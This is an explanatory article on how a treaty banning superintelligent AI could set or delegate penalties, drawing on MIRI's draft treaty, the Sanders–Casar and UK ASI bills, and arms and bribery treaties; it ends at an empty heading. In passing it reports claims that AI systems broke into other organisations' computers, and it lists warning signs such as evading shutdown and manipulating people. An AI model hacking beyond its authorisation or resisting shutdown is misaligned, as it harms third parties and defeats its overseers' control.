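# Sanctions in a treaty banning dangerous AI development: set by the treaty or left to national law

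## How a treaty can punish, and whom

A treaty is an agreement, normally written, in which states take on duties towards each other under international law. States have used treaties to ban chemical weapons, bribery of foreign officials and trade in endangered animals. Several groups have drafted treaties that would ban some kinds of AI development, chiefly the building of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks.

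A treaty banning dangerous AI development can set the punishment for violators itself, down to the number of years in prison, or it can prohibit the conduct and leave each government to punish it under its own law. As of early December 2026, no treaty bans the development of any class of AI system. The evidence on both designs therefore comes from treaties on weapons, cloning, bribery, wildlife, ozone and climate, and it applies only as far as those subjects resemble AI.

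### Whom a treaty binds

A treaty binds the states that accept it, called states parties, and ordinarily nobody else. Suppose a hundred countries agree to a training-compute threshold, a limit on the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that anyone may use to train an AI system. A company in one of those countries then trains a system above the limit. The company has not broken the treaty, because it is not a party to it, but its government may have if the text required governments to stop such training. Whether the company has broken any law depends on what its national legislature has enacted.

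International law does not generally treat the acts of a private firm as acts of the state. A clause in which governments promise only not to build ASI themselves therefore does not cover private laboratories, which do most of the work at the frontier. To cover them, the clause has to oblige each state to prevent anyone on its territory from building ASI. If a laboratory then carries out a banned training run, the state is responsible for failing to prevent it, not for the run itself.

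International law places criminal responsibility directly on individuals for a few acts: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. The International Criminal Court tries people for these crimes. Training a large model is not one of them, and the court has no jurisdiction over companies.

A treaty can punish people and companies through penalties, such as prison, fines or dissolution, and it can punish states that break it through inter-state sanctions, such as lost voting rights or trade restrictions. Penalties suit cases where a firm defies its own government. They are close to useless when the government runs the forbidden project itself or shelters a favoured company, because the prosecutors work for that government. Inter-state sanctions suit those cases, but they are a clumsy response to one rogue start-up in a country that is honestly trying to comply.

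### Why national law has to do the punishing

Implementing legislation is the national law that a state passes to carry out its treaty duties. How much a state needs it depends on its constitution. In the United Kingdom, ministers can ratify a treaty, but ratification does not change domestic law, so a British judge has no offence to apply until Parliament passes an Act. Australia and India work in much the same way. The Netherlands and France need implementing legislation less. Once the government has ratified and published a treaty, it becomes part of domestic law, and judges can apply provisions that are precise enough.

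The United States Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law, but American judges regard many treaties as "non-self-executing", meaning they have no force in court until Congress legislates. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas courts did not have to follow a judgment of the International Court of Justice because no statute gave it domestic effect, even though the United States had a treaty duty to comply with it.

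Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its own law to excuse a failure to meet its treaty obligations. A state that ratifies an AI ban but never legislates can therefore be in breach of the treaty, even though its national law still allows a laboratory to train a model that the treaty prohibits. The UK normally avoids this gap by legislating before it ratifies.

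Even where judges apply treaties directly, criminal punishment nearly always needs a statute, because the legality principle allows a court to punish someone only under a law that defined the offence and the penalty before the person acted. This lets people know beforehand what is forbidden and stops officials from inventing crimes to punish people they dislike. Most states have accepted a version of the principle in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN human rights treaty of 1966.

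If an engineer were prosecuted under a bare treaty prohibition, such as "States parties shall not permit the development of artificial superintelligence," her lawyer could point out that it applies to governments, not engineers. It doesn't specify whether "development" covers writing the training code, renting out the chips or putting up the money, or whether she had to know what the system would become. It also sets no penalty, so the judge would have to make one up. American law has been strict about this since *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin* (1812), in which the Supreme Court held that before a federal judge can convict, Congress must make the act a crime, attach a punishment and give a court jurisdiction, none of which this prohibition does.

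A bare prohibition usually fails, but not always. The Covenant's rule against retroactive punishment accepts offences under international law as well as national law, so a treaty could in principle define a crime precisely enough for a court to apply. This is harder for ASI than for most subjects. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI 'catastrophe for humanity'* points out that an enforceable definition would require regulators to determine when improvement across a broad range of capabilities becomes unacceptable. A compute threshold is easier to defend because an engineer can count operations before starting a training run, but may not know until afterwards whether the result outperforms people at nearly everything.

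### The scale from silence to a tribunal

The table sets out seven ways to draft the penalty clause, ordered from most to least discretion for each state. The clauses are all invented and concern the same imaginary compute limit.

| Step | Invented clause | What each state still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | "No state party shall allow training above the limit." | Everything, including whether to punish at all |
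| Necessary measures | "Each state party shall take the measures necessary to enforce the limit." | Which measures, criminal or otherwise |
| Duty to criminalise | "Each state party shall make it a crime to train above the limit knowingly." | The penalty |
| Penalty standard | "Penalties for this crime shall be effective, proportionate and dissuasive." | The penalty, subject to a general test |
| Penalty floor | "The maximum prison term for this crime shall be at least ten years." | Any higher maximum, and the sentence in each case |
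| Fixed penalty | "A company guilty of this crime shall pay a tenth of its yearly worldwide revenue." | Whether the company is guilty |
| International tribunal | "An international court shall try this crime and may impose up to thirty years in prison." | In practice, whether to arrest the suspect |

A clause that is silent on sanctions and one that requires "necessary measures" both let a government rely on something other than criminal law, such as withdrawing a data centre's operating permit. But a state with no law on the subject is already in breach of the "necessary measures" clause, whereas it arguably breaches the silent clause only once somebody trains a forbidden system.

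If a treaty requires states to make an act a crime without setting a penalty, a state could comply by imposing a fine of 500 euros. Criminalising the act would still typically give police stronger powers to search and seize. It may also help with extradition, since many extradition treaties cover only acts that both countries treat as crimes. But those treaties often also require that the crime carry at least a year in prison, so they would not cover an offence punishable only by a 500-euro fine.

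A penalty standard gives other states grounds to object to the 500-euro fine, but somebody has to apply the standard. What counts as "dissuasive" differs between a university group and a company that spends billions on computing. Each government judges its own laws and enforcement unless the treaty also provides for peer review, in which the other parties examine them on a schedule.

The penalty floor is the lowest *maximum* sentence that a country's law may set. It ensures that judges can impose a heavy sentence but does not require them to. A country whose statute allows up to twelve years satisfies the clause in the table even if a judge gives a first offender a suspended sentence.

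A fixed penalty removes that leeway but can conflict with national constitutions. Portugal's constitution forbids life imprisonment, so a treaty that prescribed life sentences would either keep Portugal out or need an exception for it. Fixed fines also become weaker penalties as inflation reduces their value and the companies that pay them grow, which is why the invented clause uses a share of revenue. In most countries, a judge would still need a national statute to impose the fixed penalty.

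The tribunal comes last because it takes the trial away from the state. The treaty need not fix exact sentences. Under the invented clause, the judges could choose any term up to thirty years. However, international courts have no police, so a government can protect the accused by not arresting him.

Under delegated penalties, each state party sets and applies the punishment. A treaty delegates penalties if it says nothing about them, requires only "necessary measures", or requires states to criminalise the conduct without addressing the punishment. Penalty floors and fixed penalties are specified penalties, because an international rule states the type or size of the punishment. A penalty standard fits neither category neatly, because each state chooses the size of the penalty but other states can complain that it is too low. A treaty can also combine these approaches, for instance a duty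 to criminalise with a standard for prison terms and a floor for fines.

### The same choice for sanctions on states

Drafters must also decide whether the treaty should set sanctions for states that break it. If it doesn't, the other parties can still respond under general international law, whereas a person or company may go unpunished everywhere if the treaty has no penalty clause for them. An injured state may take countermeasures, which means suspending a duty it owes the offender, in proportion to the injury and without force. After a serious enough breach, the Vienna Convention also lets the other parties suspend or end the treaty, under certain conditions.

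This in effect delegates punishment to each government, which chooses its own response. A large trading partner's response will hurt more than a small one's. Suspending the treaty is also a poor remedy for breaking a ban on dangerous AI, since it would free everyone else to build the dangerous system too.

The drafters can instead write the sanction into the treaty. A hypothetical clause might read: "Within thirty days of a finding of breach, every state party shall stop selling AI chips to the offender." The legality principle does not prevent this, because losing access to chips is not a criminal punishment. A softer version would let the parties vote on the response, but they would then have to agree in each case to punish another party.

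A treaty can set penalties for states independently of whether it sets them for individuals. It could specify trade restrictions against states and leave prison terms entirely to national law, or do the reverse. Calling a treaty "strict" or "weak" on enforcement is therefore unclear without specifying whether the label refers to penalties for states or for individuals.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

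Governments have made several announcements about AI this autumn, but none contains a ban, so not even the first row of the table applies to them.

The United States and China came closest to a formal arrangement, after a summit in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the US version has "super intelligence" where the Chinese version has "AI". They set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, later said he expected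 the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Such a comparison would be an exchange of information, and neither government has promised to refrain from building anything.

The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks included this, according to the US broadcaster VOA. Xi called more generally for AI to remain "under human control", according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will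 Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

States can in principle bind themselves orally, so the lack of a document does not by itself prevent the understanding from being legally binding. But it makes the content hard to establish, because the fullest public version is one side's television interview. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments have also yet to settle which operations count as major. The understanding concerns only the use of AI in war, so a laboratory could train any system without breaching it.

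President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It is not a treaty, since only one state took part. According to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*, the accord says each company should have internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is legally voluntary, although the text leaves room for the measures to become law later. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

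The accord's signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, and the text uses "will" only where the companies undertake to meet regularly. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that a government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement because nobody can ever show that a company has violated them. CFIUS is the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks and negotiates binding conditions with companies, and the article's author worked there.

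The United States does not look close to backing a ban. Trump has said the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline for US legislation that would let the government block unsafe models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) notes that the outline does not call for a pause or a ban, and Amodei wrote that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects them to discuss unresolved tariff issues.

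For now, penalties for building superintelligence exist only in proposals, either treaty drafts from outside government or national bills such as Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new US Congress convenes in January.

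## What AI treaty drafts and national bills say about penalties

The drafts of an AI treaty leave prison terms and fines to national law. They go into more detail about what states may do to each other, and one allows military strikes on AI hardware. The figures for penalties on people and companies come from two national bills, one American and one British, whose sponsors also want an international ban.

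### What the treaty texts require for people and companies

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that argues that ASI built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. One version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in September 2025 on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two months later, a research paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), set out a similar plan.

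The web draft defines ASI as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can measure that before training a system, so the draft limits the computing used in training. Each state party must ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and, for existing models, further training that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. It must also report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the 10²⁴ limit.

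Article IV, which contains the training limits, obliges states not to permit training runs that exceed them but attaches no penalty. Penalties appear in Article IX, which enforces a separate ban on "Restricted Research", meaning work on AI methods that could advance towards ASI or make the treaty harder to verify. Each party must have a domestic agency that tells researchers in neighbouring fields what is off limits and penalises those who do it anyway. The penalties "shall be proportionate" to how serious the violation is, and they "should" be heavy enough to deter. Each party must also pass any laws the agency needs to impose these penalties.

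This is a fairly loose penalty standard. Treaty drafters normally use "shall" for a duty and "should" for a recommendation, so a government with trivial fines could argue that it had met the binding half of the standard. MIRI's drafters warn that they are not well versed in international law, so the choice of words may be an accident. Article IX also doesn't require criminal penalties. It assigns enforcement to an agency, and in most countries an agency can fine a company or withdraw its licence, but only a court can imprison someone.

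Two other provisions would cause trouble if a legislature copied them into a criminal statute. They let the ISIA's Director-General change the training limits or the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would be a security risk. A change lapses after thirty days unless the agency's Executive Council approves it. Acting this quickly makes sense if somebody discovers a dangerous new training method. But a project that was lawful on Monday could break the rules by Wednesday, and under the legality principle a court could punish the researcher only for what she did after the law changed. National law would have to adopt the agency's changes automatically, which some constitutions may not allow for crimes.

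The draft also presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is trying to build ASI. This spares governments a pointless argument about motives. In a criminal trial, however, the prosecution would not have to prove that intent, which is the most serious part of the charge, and the defence would object that this violates the presumption of innocence.

A footnote in the web draft's commentary suggests a much harsher measure that is not in the draft's clauses. Parties could explore extending crimes against humanity, as defined in the International Criminal Court's Rome Statute, to researchers who deliberately seek to develop ASI "at the expense of the people of Earth". Even if states adopted this wording, it might miss most of the people it is meant to cover, because an engineer who sincerely expects superintelligence to cure diseases would deny that she was building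 it at anyone's expense.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is an older and simpler proposal. Its main provision bans developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computing power. It also includes whistleblower protections, emergency plans and a commitment to negotiate an international agency that would enforce the treaty. States would accept the cap first and settle the agency's powers later, which makes the treaty easier to sign but leaves open whether the agency could punish anyone.

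Governments have so far negotiated one broad AI treaty open to countries worldwide, and it is far milder than any of these proposals. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day. It takes effect three months after five signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

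The convention requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or a ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that makes the assessment and decides against a ban has complied. The clause covers only uses of AI. Research and development on systems not yet available for use mostly falls outside the convention, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would probably not cover a dangerous training run inside a laboratory.

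Parties to the convention must take appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures to carry it out, so they need not use criminal law. They must also provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI systems, as far as their existing international obligations require. Remedies help victims after the harm, such as people denied a welfare payment by a faulty system, so they are of little use against a technology that critics fear could kill everyone.

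### What states could do to each other

The MIRI web draft allows much stronger measures against states. Under Article XII, a state party may take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that any state or other actor is building ASI in breach of the draft's rules, or is about to. The target need not have joined the treaty. These actions include cyber operations to sabotage AI development, seizure of large groups of AI chips, and military action to destroy AI hardware.

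Outside emergencies, these actions are a last resort. The acting state should first try other approaches, such as trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. But the article doesn't require any party to impose these measures, and it doesn't specify how much trade to restrict or for how long. In the previous section's terms, it lists inter-state sanctions and leaves the choice to each government. One party might launch an airstrike on a state that broke the ban while another kept selling it chips, although other articles of the draft restrict who may own chips.

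Under the article, force must be necessary and proportionate, and a state may not use it to change a regime or annex territory. The acting state must publish a statement naming the activities and assets it is targeting and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop if the ISIA certifies that the forbidden activity has ended, if the target gives up or destroys the chips, or if the acting state decides that the threat has abated.

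The Executive Council reviews each action and can find that it was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed. The council has fifteen seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and would decide such cases by majority vote without a veto. It could therefore rule against the United States or China, either of which could veto a Security Council resolution against itself. The weakness is that the article does not require the council's approval before a strike, and a finding of abuse only allows further steps under the draft's dispute procedure.

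Article XII bases all this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and states disagree about how far it lets them strike first. A training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, so the draft relies on a very broad reading of the Charter, which prevails over other treaties where they conflict. Parties to the draft treaty would also promise not to retaliate against a properly conducted strike, but that promise would not bind countries outside the treaty, which may well retaliate if their data centres are bombed.

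The plan by Scher and colleagues relies more openly on the two strongest AI powers. The United States and China lead the coalition and are the first members of its governing council, which can expand. Against other countries, the coalition would use "standard international pressure", such as sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt ASI development if necessary. This seems workable against a small state that depends on American or Chinese trade. It is much less clear what happens if one of the two leaders cheats, since the council's only other founding member would be the country accusing it. The plan supports each power's own intelligence gathering, so that neither has to take the other's word. That helps detect a breach but doesn't settle who punishes it.

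The Council of Europe's convention has no comparable sanctions. Parties meet in a conference, report on what they have done, and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

### Two bills that would create the crimes

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, sponsor the American bill. They probably introduced it after 3 September 2026, the date given in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* and the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). That day, Sanders's Senate office called the bill "forthcoming" in its release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. In a later release, which the Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors said they had "today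 introduced" the bill. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* dates Sanders's words in that release to 23 September.

The sponsors later narrowed the crime. Sanders and Casar's early September summary covered AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that this wording covered models already on sale. In the later version, carried by the Orlando Advocate, the system has to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover AI able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the government.

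According to the Hong Kong outlet HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, the bill forbids developing, deploying, possessing or funding artificial superintelligence or systems that show warning signs of it. These signs include evading shutdown, hacking without authorisation, helping to design weapons of mass destruction and improving themselves. The bill would also pause the development of advanced systems at or above 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has safety rules in place.

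The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Its prospects have improved a little since the autumn. HK01 reports that the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and that Yassamin Ansari, a sponsor of the House version, wants the new Congress to make a pause on advanced AI a priority on its first day. President Trump could still veto the bill.

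ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the British *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, meaning that it comes from an individual member and not from the government. Such bills very rarely become law, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. But this one has 42 sections and shows what detailed implementing legislation could look like.

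It defines ASI as an AI that can seriously damage British national security because it can neutralise, displace or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition includes no compute limit or comparison with human intelligence.

### Who could go to prison

The American bill sets a maximum prison sentence of 20 years. Tom's Guide reports that this maximum applies to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside any company, who break the law recklessly. HK01 reports that employees who don't make the decisions would instead be banned from the industry for ten years. The ban would apply, for example, to an engineer who trained a banned model on her manager's orders.

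Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison holds for a related crime, helping the nuclear weapons programme of a foreign terrorist power, which carries a maximum of 20 years. But since 2004, federal law has punished unlawful participation in developing an atomic weapon with at least 25 years in prison, so the bill would punish building ASI less severely than building a bomb.

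The British bill sets a maximum penalty of life imprisonment and no minimum. A person commits the main offence by intentionally doing work designed to develop or facilitate ASI, or by recklessly disregarding the risk of doing so. It is no defence that the work was meant to be beneficial, followed a voluntary safety code or was secondary to other research.

The rules on recklessness matter most, because few companies would admit to building a system that could overpower the army. Suppose a laboratory trains a general-purpose model and the model becomes much better at breaking into computers on its own. ControlAI lists this as one of four "precursor skills", along with manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A material improvement in any of them creates a presumption that there was a substantial risk of developing ASI. The prosecution would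 still have to show that the laboratory ignored that risk, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would have stopped. Skipping a connected precaution that the Home Secretary had prescribed would be enough to prove recklessness, unless there was evidence to the contrary.

Automated AI research carries the same maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The bill makes it an offence to work intentionally towards AI systems that do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research and no human has approved them before each main stage. A company could commit this offence without coming close to building ASI. This may be the bill's most important prohibition in practice, because a court can establish who approved an experiment far more easily than it can judge whether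 a model could defeat the British state.

Junior staff get less protection than under the American bill. Anyone who is partly responsible for another person's offence, or who takes part in the activities behind it, counts as having committed it. To use the defence, the accused must show that she did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known she was doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. At sentencing, however, the judge must consider how much control the offender had and whether she held a senior post.

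### What would happen to the company

Under the American bill, a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk describes this as forcing the company to dissolve and cancelling its charter. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With Corporate Death Penalty* reports that when Sanders announced the bill, his office did not explain how the penalty would work or whether the company's assets would be sold. Later reports say a company could also lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit the assets and intellectual property connected with the violation.

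Individual states, often Delaware, charter most American companies, so a federal dissolution would need its own procedure. An American court also could not dissolve a company registered in China or France, although it could shut down the company's business in the United States. Prosecutors might also hesitate to use such a severe penalty. Dissolving Google because one research team broke the law would also end a search engine and an email service that much of the world uses.

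The British bill relies on fines. The maximum is £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is greater, the same formula as in the UK's Online Safety Act 2023. (The EU's AI Act also ties its largest fines to turnover.) The £18 million figure applies only to organisations with a turnover below £180 million. A company with a turnover of £20 billion could be fined up to £2 billion. If the offence continues, the court can add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day, or about £2.7 million a day for the same company.

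A rich company might regard even that as a cost of doing business. Forfeiture is probably more effective. After a conviction, the court must confiscate the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the training data, the code and the hardware, and must order their destruction, except for anything needed as evidence or for an investigation. This removes the dangerous system as well as punishing its maker, but the court cannot confiscate copies already sent abroad.

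Lesser violations would carry lighter penalties, with up to two years in prison for hiding information from the authorities or disobeying an order to suspend work. The Home Secretary would set, by regulation, the maximum fine for companies that ignore the prescribed precautions. Parliament would therefore leave part of the penalty to a minister, as a treaty does when it leaves penalties to states.

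The precautions clause also contains a mistake that shows how exact criminal drafting has to be. In the text published by ControlAI, section 20 sets the fine for "an offence under section 13(7)". But section 13(7) covers when the Home Secretary must review a document, and the offence is in section 13(9). Read literally, the text sets no penalty for that offence. Parliament could easily correct this, but a court applying the legality principle might refuse to do so.

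### Where the national bills stop

The British offences apply only to activities in the United Kingdom. An activity counts if a substantial part of its technical, computational or organisational work takes place there, and a person overseas who directs that work can also be guilty. A company that rented chips in Norway but ran the project from London might therefore still commit an offence, but it would not if it moved the whole project to Norway. The bill binds the Crown, so government laboratories have no general exemption, although the Home Secretary, who would enforce it, belongs to the same government.

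Both bills address other countries through diplomacy. The American bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and to use measures such as export controls to prevent ASI elsewhere. The British bill would oblige the Home Secretary to seek a treaty for a worldwide ban, with inspection and "enforcement arrangements adequate to provide a reasonable degree of assurance of compliance", but it doesn't specify whether the treaty should set penalties for people, sanctions for states or both.

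| Text | Conduct banned | Who faces punishment | Who sets the penalty | Size | State in breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It draft (MIRI) | Building ASI; training above 10²⁴ FLOP; restricted research | Researchers and organisations that do restricted research | Each state, under a general standard | No figure | Other parties may use sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| Council of Europe convention | No AI development; states assess whether to ban some uses | Nobody specified | Each state | No figure | Negotiation and reporting |
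| Sanders and Casar bill | Building or deploying ASI; some dangerous systems | Individuals and companies | US Congress | Up to 20 years; dissolution | Seeks agreements and export controls |
| UK bill, ControlAI text | Building, deploying or operating ASI; automated AI research | Individuals and companies | UK Parliament, partly the Home Secretary | Up to life; £18 million or 10% of turnover | Seeks a treaty with enforcement arrangements |

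Neither bill would fully implement the MIRI draft. The British bill has no training limit. The threshold for the American pause is ten times higher than the treaty's, so the pause would not cover a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A government that allowed such a run would still breach the treaty. A country that had passed either bill would need to amend it to comply.

### The arguments over a criminal ban

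Bernie Sanders argues that the companies are losing control of their own systems and cannot be left to police themselves. In a release, his Senate office cites cases in which AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computers. It also notes that all three companies had promised to pause or stop if their models became too dangerous, and accuses them of taking no meaningful steps to honour that promise. The bill would make the promise a legal duty. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

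Sobel made the British case in terms of sovereignty, telling Parliament that a superintelligent system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, endorsed the American bill because he thinks the current path will most likely end in an "existential catastrophe", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

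These arguments support a ban, but they don't by themselves show that engineers should go to prison. The American sponsors' comparison with nuclear weapons comes closest to justifying that. A stronger reason is that a fine deters a company only if it exceeds what the company expects to gain by breaking the ban. A company that expects to earn trillions from superintelligence might accept a fine of 10% of turnover, which its shareholders would bear, but its chief executive would have to serve a prison sentence personally.

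The main objection to the American bill is that China would carry on. Sanders replied in the Los Angeles Times that the two countries would have to cooperate, as Reagan and Gorbachev did on nuclear weapons. Supporters of a global ban partly concede the objection. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. That is a good argument against relying on a national ban for long, but a weaker one against passing a ban as part of a treaty, since a government that has already made the conduct a crime can ratify faster.

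Civil liberties are another concern, besides the vague definitions and Amodei's doubts about feasibility. Article IX of the MIRI draft suggests that international inspectors could monitor the jobs and whereabouts of people who used to do restricted research, even if they have broken no law. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the risk is smaller than on the present course.

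Heavy sentences could also make the ban less safe, because a researcher who stumbles on a dangerous training method and faces life in prison has a strong reason to keep quiet. To address this, the MIRI draft requires a secure channel for reporting inadvertent discoveries. The ControlAI text requires rules that protect whistleblowers and people who report their own mistakes, provided they took the prescribed precautions. But the British offences would take effect three months after the bill became law. The Home Secretary would have six months to write the rules, so for up to three months a researcher could face a life sentence without that protection.

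## How a delegated penalty travels from treaty text to a court

The MIRI draft leaves penalties to each government, as treaties on crime usually do. Sean Murphy's 2016 report for the United Nations, written to help prepare a treaty on crimes against humanity, concludes that treaties on crime let each state choose a punishment to fit the offender and the offence. The legal scholar Neil Boister uses the term "transnational criminal law" for this arrangement, in which a treaty describes the conduct and states use their own criminal law to suppress it.

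Suppose a treaty requires each state party to make it a crime to train an AI system above a set limit, "punishable by appropriate penalties." A Danish engineer trains such a system in a rented data centre in Malaysia and then moves to Brazil. Before she can go to prison, at least one of Denmark, Malaysia and Brazil must have made the act a crime, attached a serious penalty and extended its law to her case. Its police then have to find the evidence, a prosecutor has to bring charges and a judge has to pass sentence. The case can fail at any of these steps, sometimes without any government clearly breaking the treaty.

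### What the wording obliges a government to do

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 gives governments wide discretion in how they carry it out. Article IV requires each party to prohibit biological weapons and prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from making them, but it doesn't mention crimes or penalties. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, quotes the article in full in *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention* and says the necessary measures depend on each state's circumstances and legal system.

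The 1948 Genocide Convention (United Nations, 1951) requires states to set penalties for genocide and for conspiracy, incitement, attempt and complicity. States can turn this into a statute fairly easily, because the convention already describes acts by individuals.

Arms treaties are harder to convert into national criminal law because they mostly prohibit actions by states. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 addresses this by requiring states to impose penal sanctions on people who do what the treaty forbids states to do. According to a checklist from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2006), national law should therefore punish every activity the treaty bans. A statute that punished people for laying mines but not for making them would be incomplete.

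The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses the same method and adds companies. Article VII, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, covers people and organisations ("natural and legal persons") on a state's territory. It also requires the state to extend its criminal law to its citizens wherever they are, but this requirement mentions only natural persons. A French company could therefore make a chemical weapon abroad with foreign staff without breaking any law that the article requires France to pass.

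The 1984 UN *Convention against Torture* has separate articles on the penalty, jurisdiction, the first inquiry and the handover of suspects. The 1970 Hague Hijacking Convention calls for "severe penalties", according to a summary by the RCC, a body for cooperation in south-east Europe. That wording sounds tougher, but neither treaty specifies the length of a prison term.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, has the most detailed clauses in its *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997). Article 3 requires penalties comparable to those a country imposes for bribing its own officials, with prison terms long enough to permit extradition. Other governments can measure a country's penalties against these standards, which they could not do if the treaty only required "severe" penalties.

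| Treaty and article | Operative words | What the words add |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, IV | "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" | A duty to act, with no mention of crime |
| Genocide Convention, V | "effective penalties for persons guilty of genocide" | Legislation with penalties |
| Hague Hijacking Convention, 2 | "severe penalties" | Heavy punishment, undefined |
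| Mine Ban Treaty, 9 | "including the imposition of penal sanctions" | Criminal law for acts the treaty forbids to states |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, VII | "natural and legal persons"; "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality" | Companies at home; citizens abroad |
| Convention against Torture, 4 | "appropriate penalties which take into account their grave nature" | A duty to criminalise and a penalty standard |
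| Convention against Torture, 5 | "establish its jurisdiction over the offences" | Power to try cases with a foreign element |
| Convention against Torture, 6 | "immediately make a preliminary inquiry into the facts" | Investigation of suspects on the territory |
| Convention against Torture, 7 | "if it does not extradite him, submit the case to its competent authorities" | Extradite or prosecute |
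| OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, 3 | "effective, proportionate and dissuasive criminal penalties" | A penalty standard, with a national comparison |
| OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, 5 | "shall not be influenced by considerations of national economic interest" | Protection for prosecutors |

### Passing a statute

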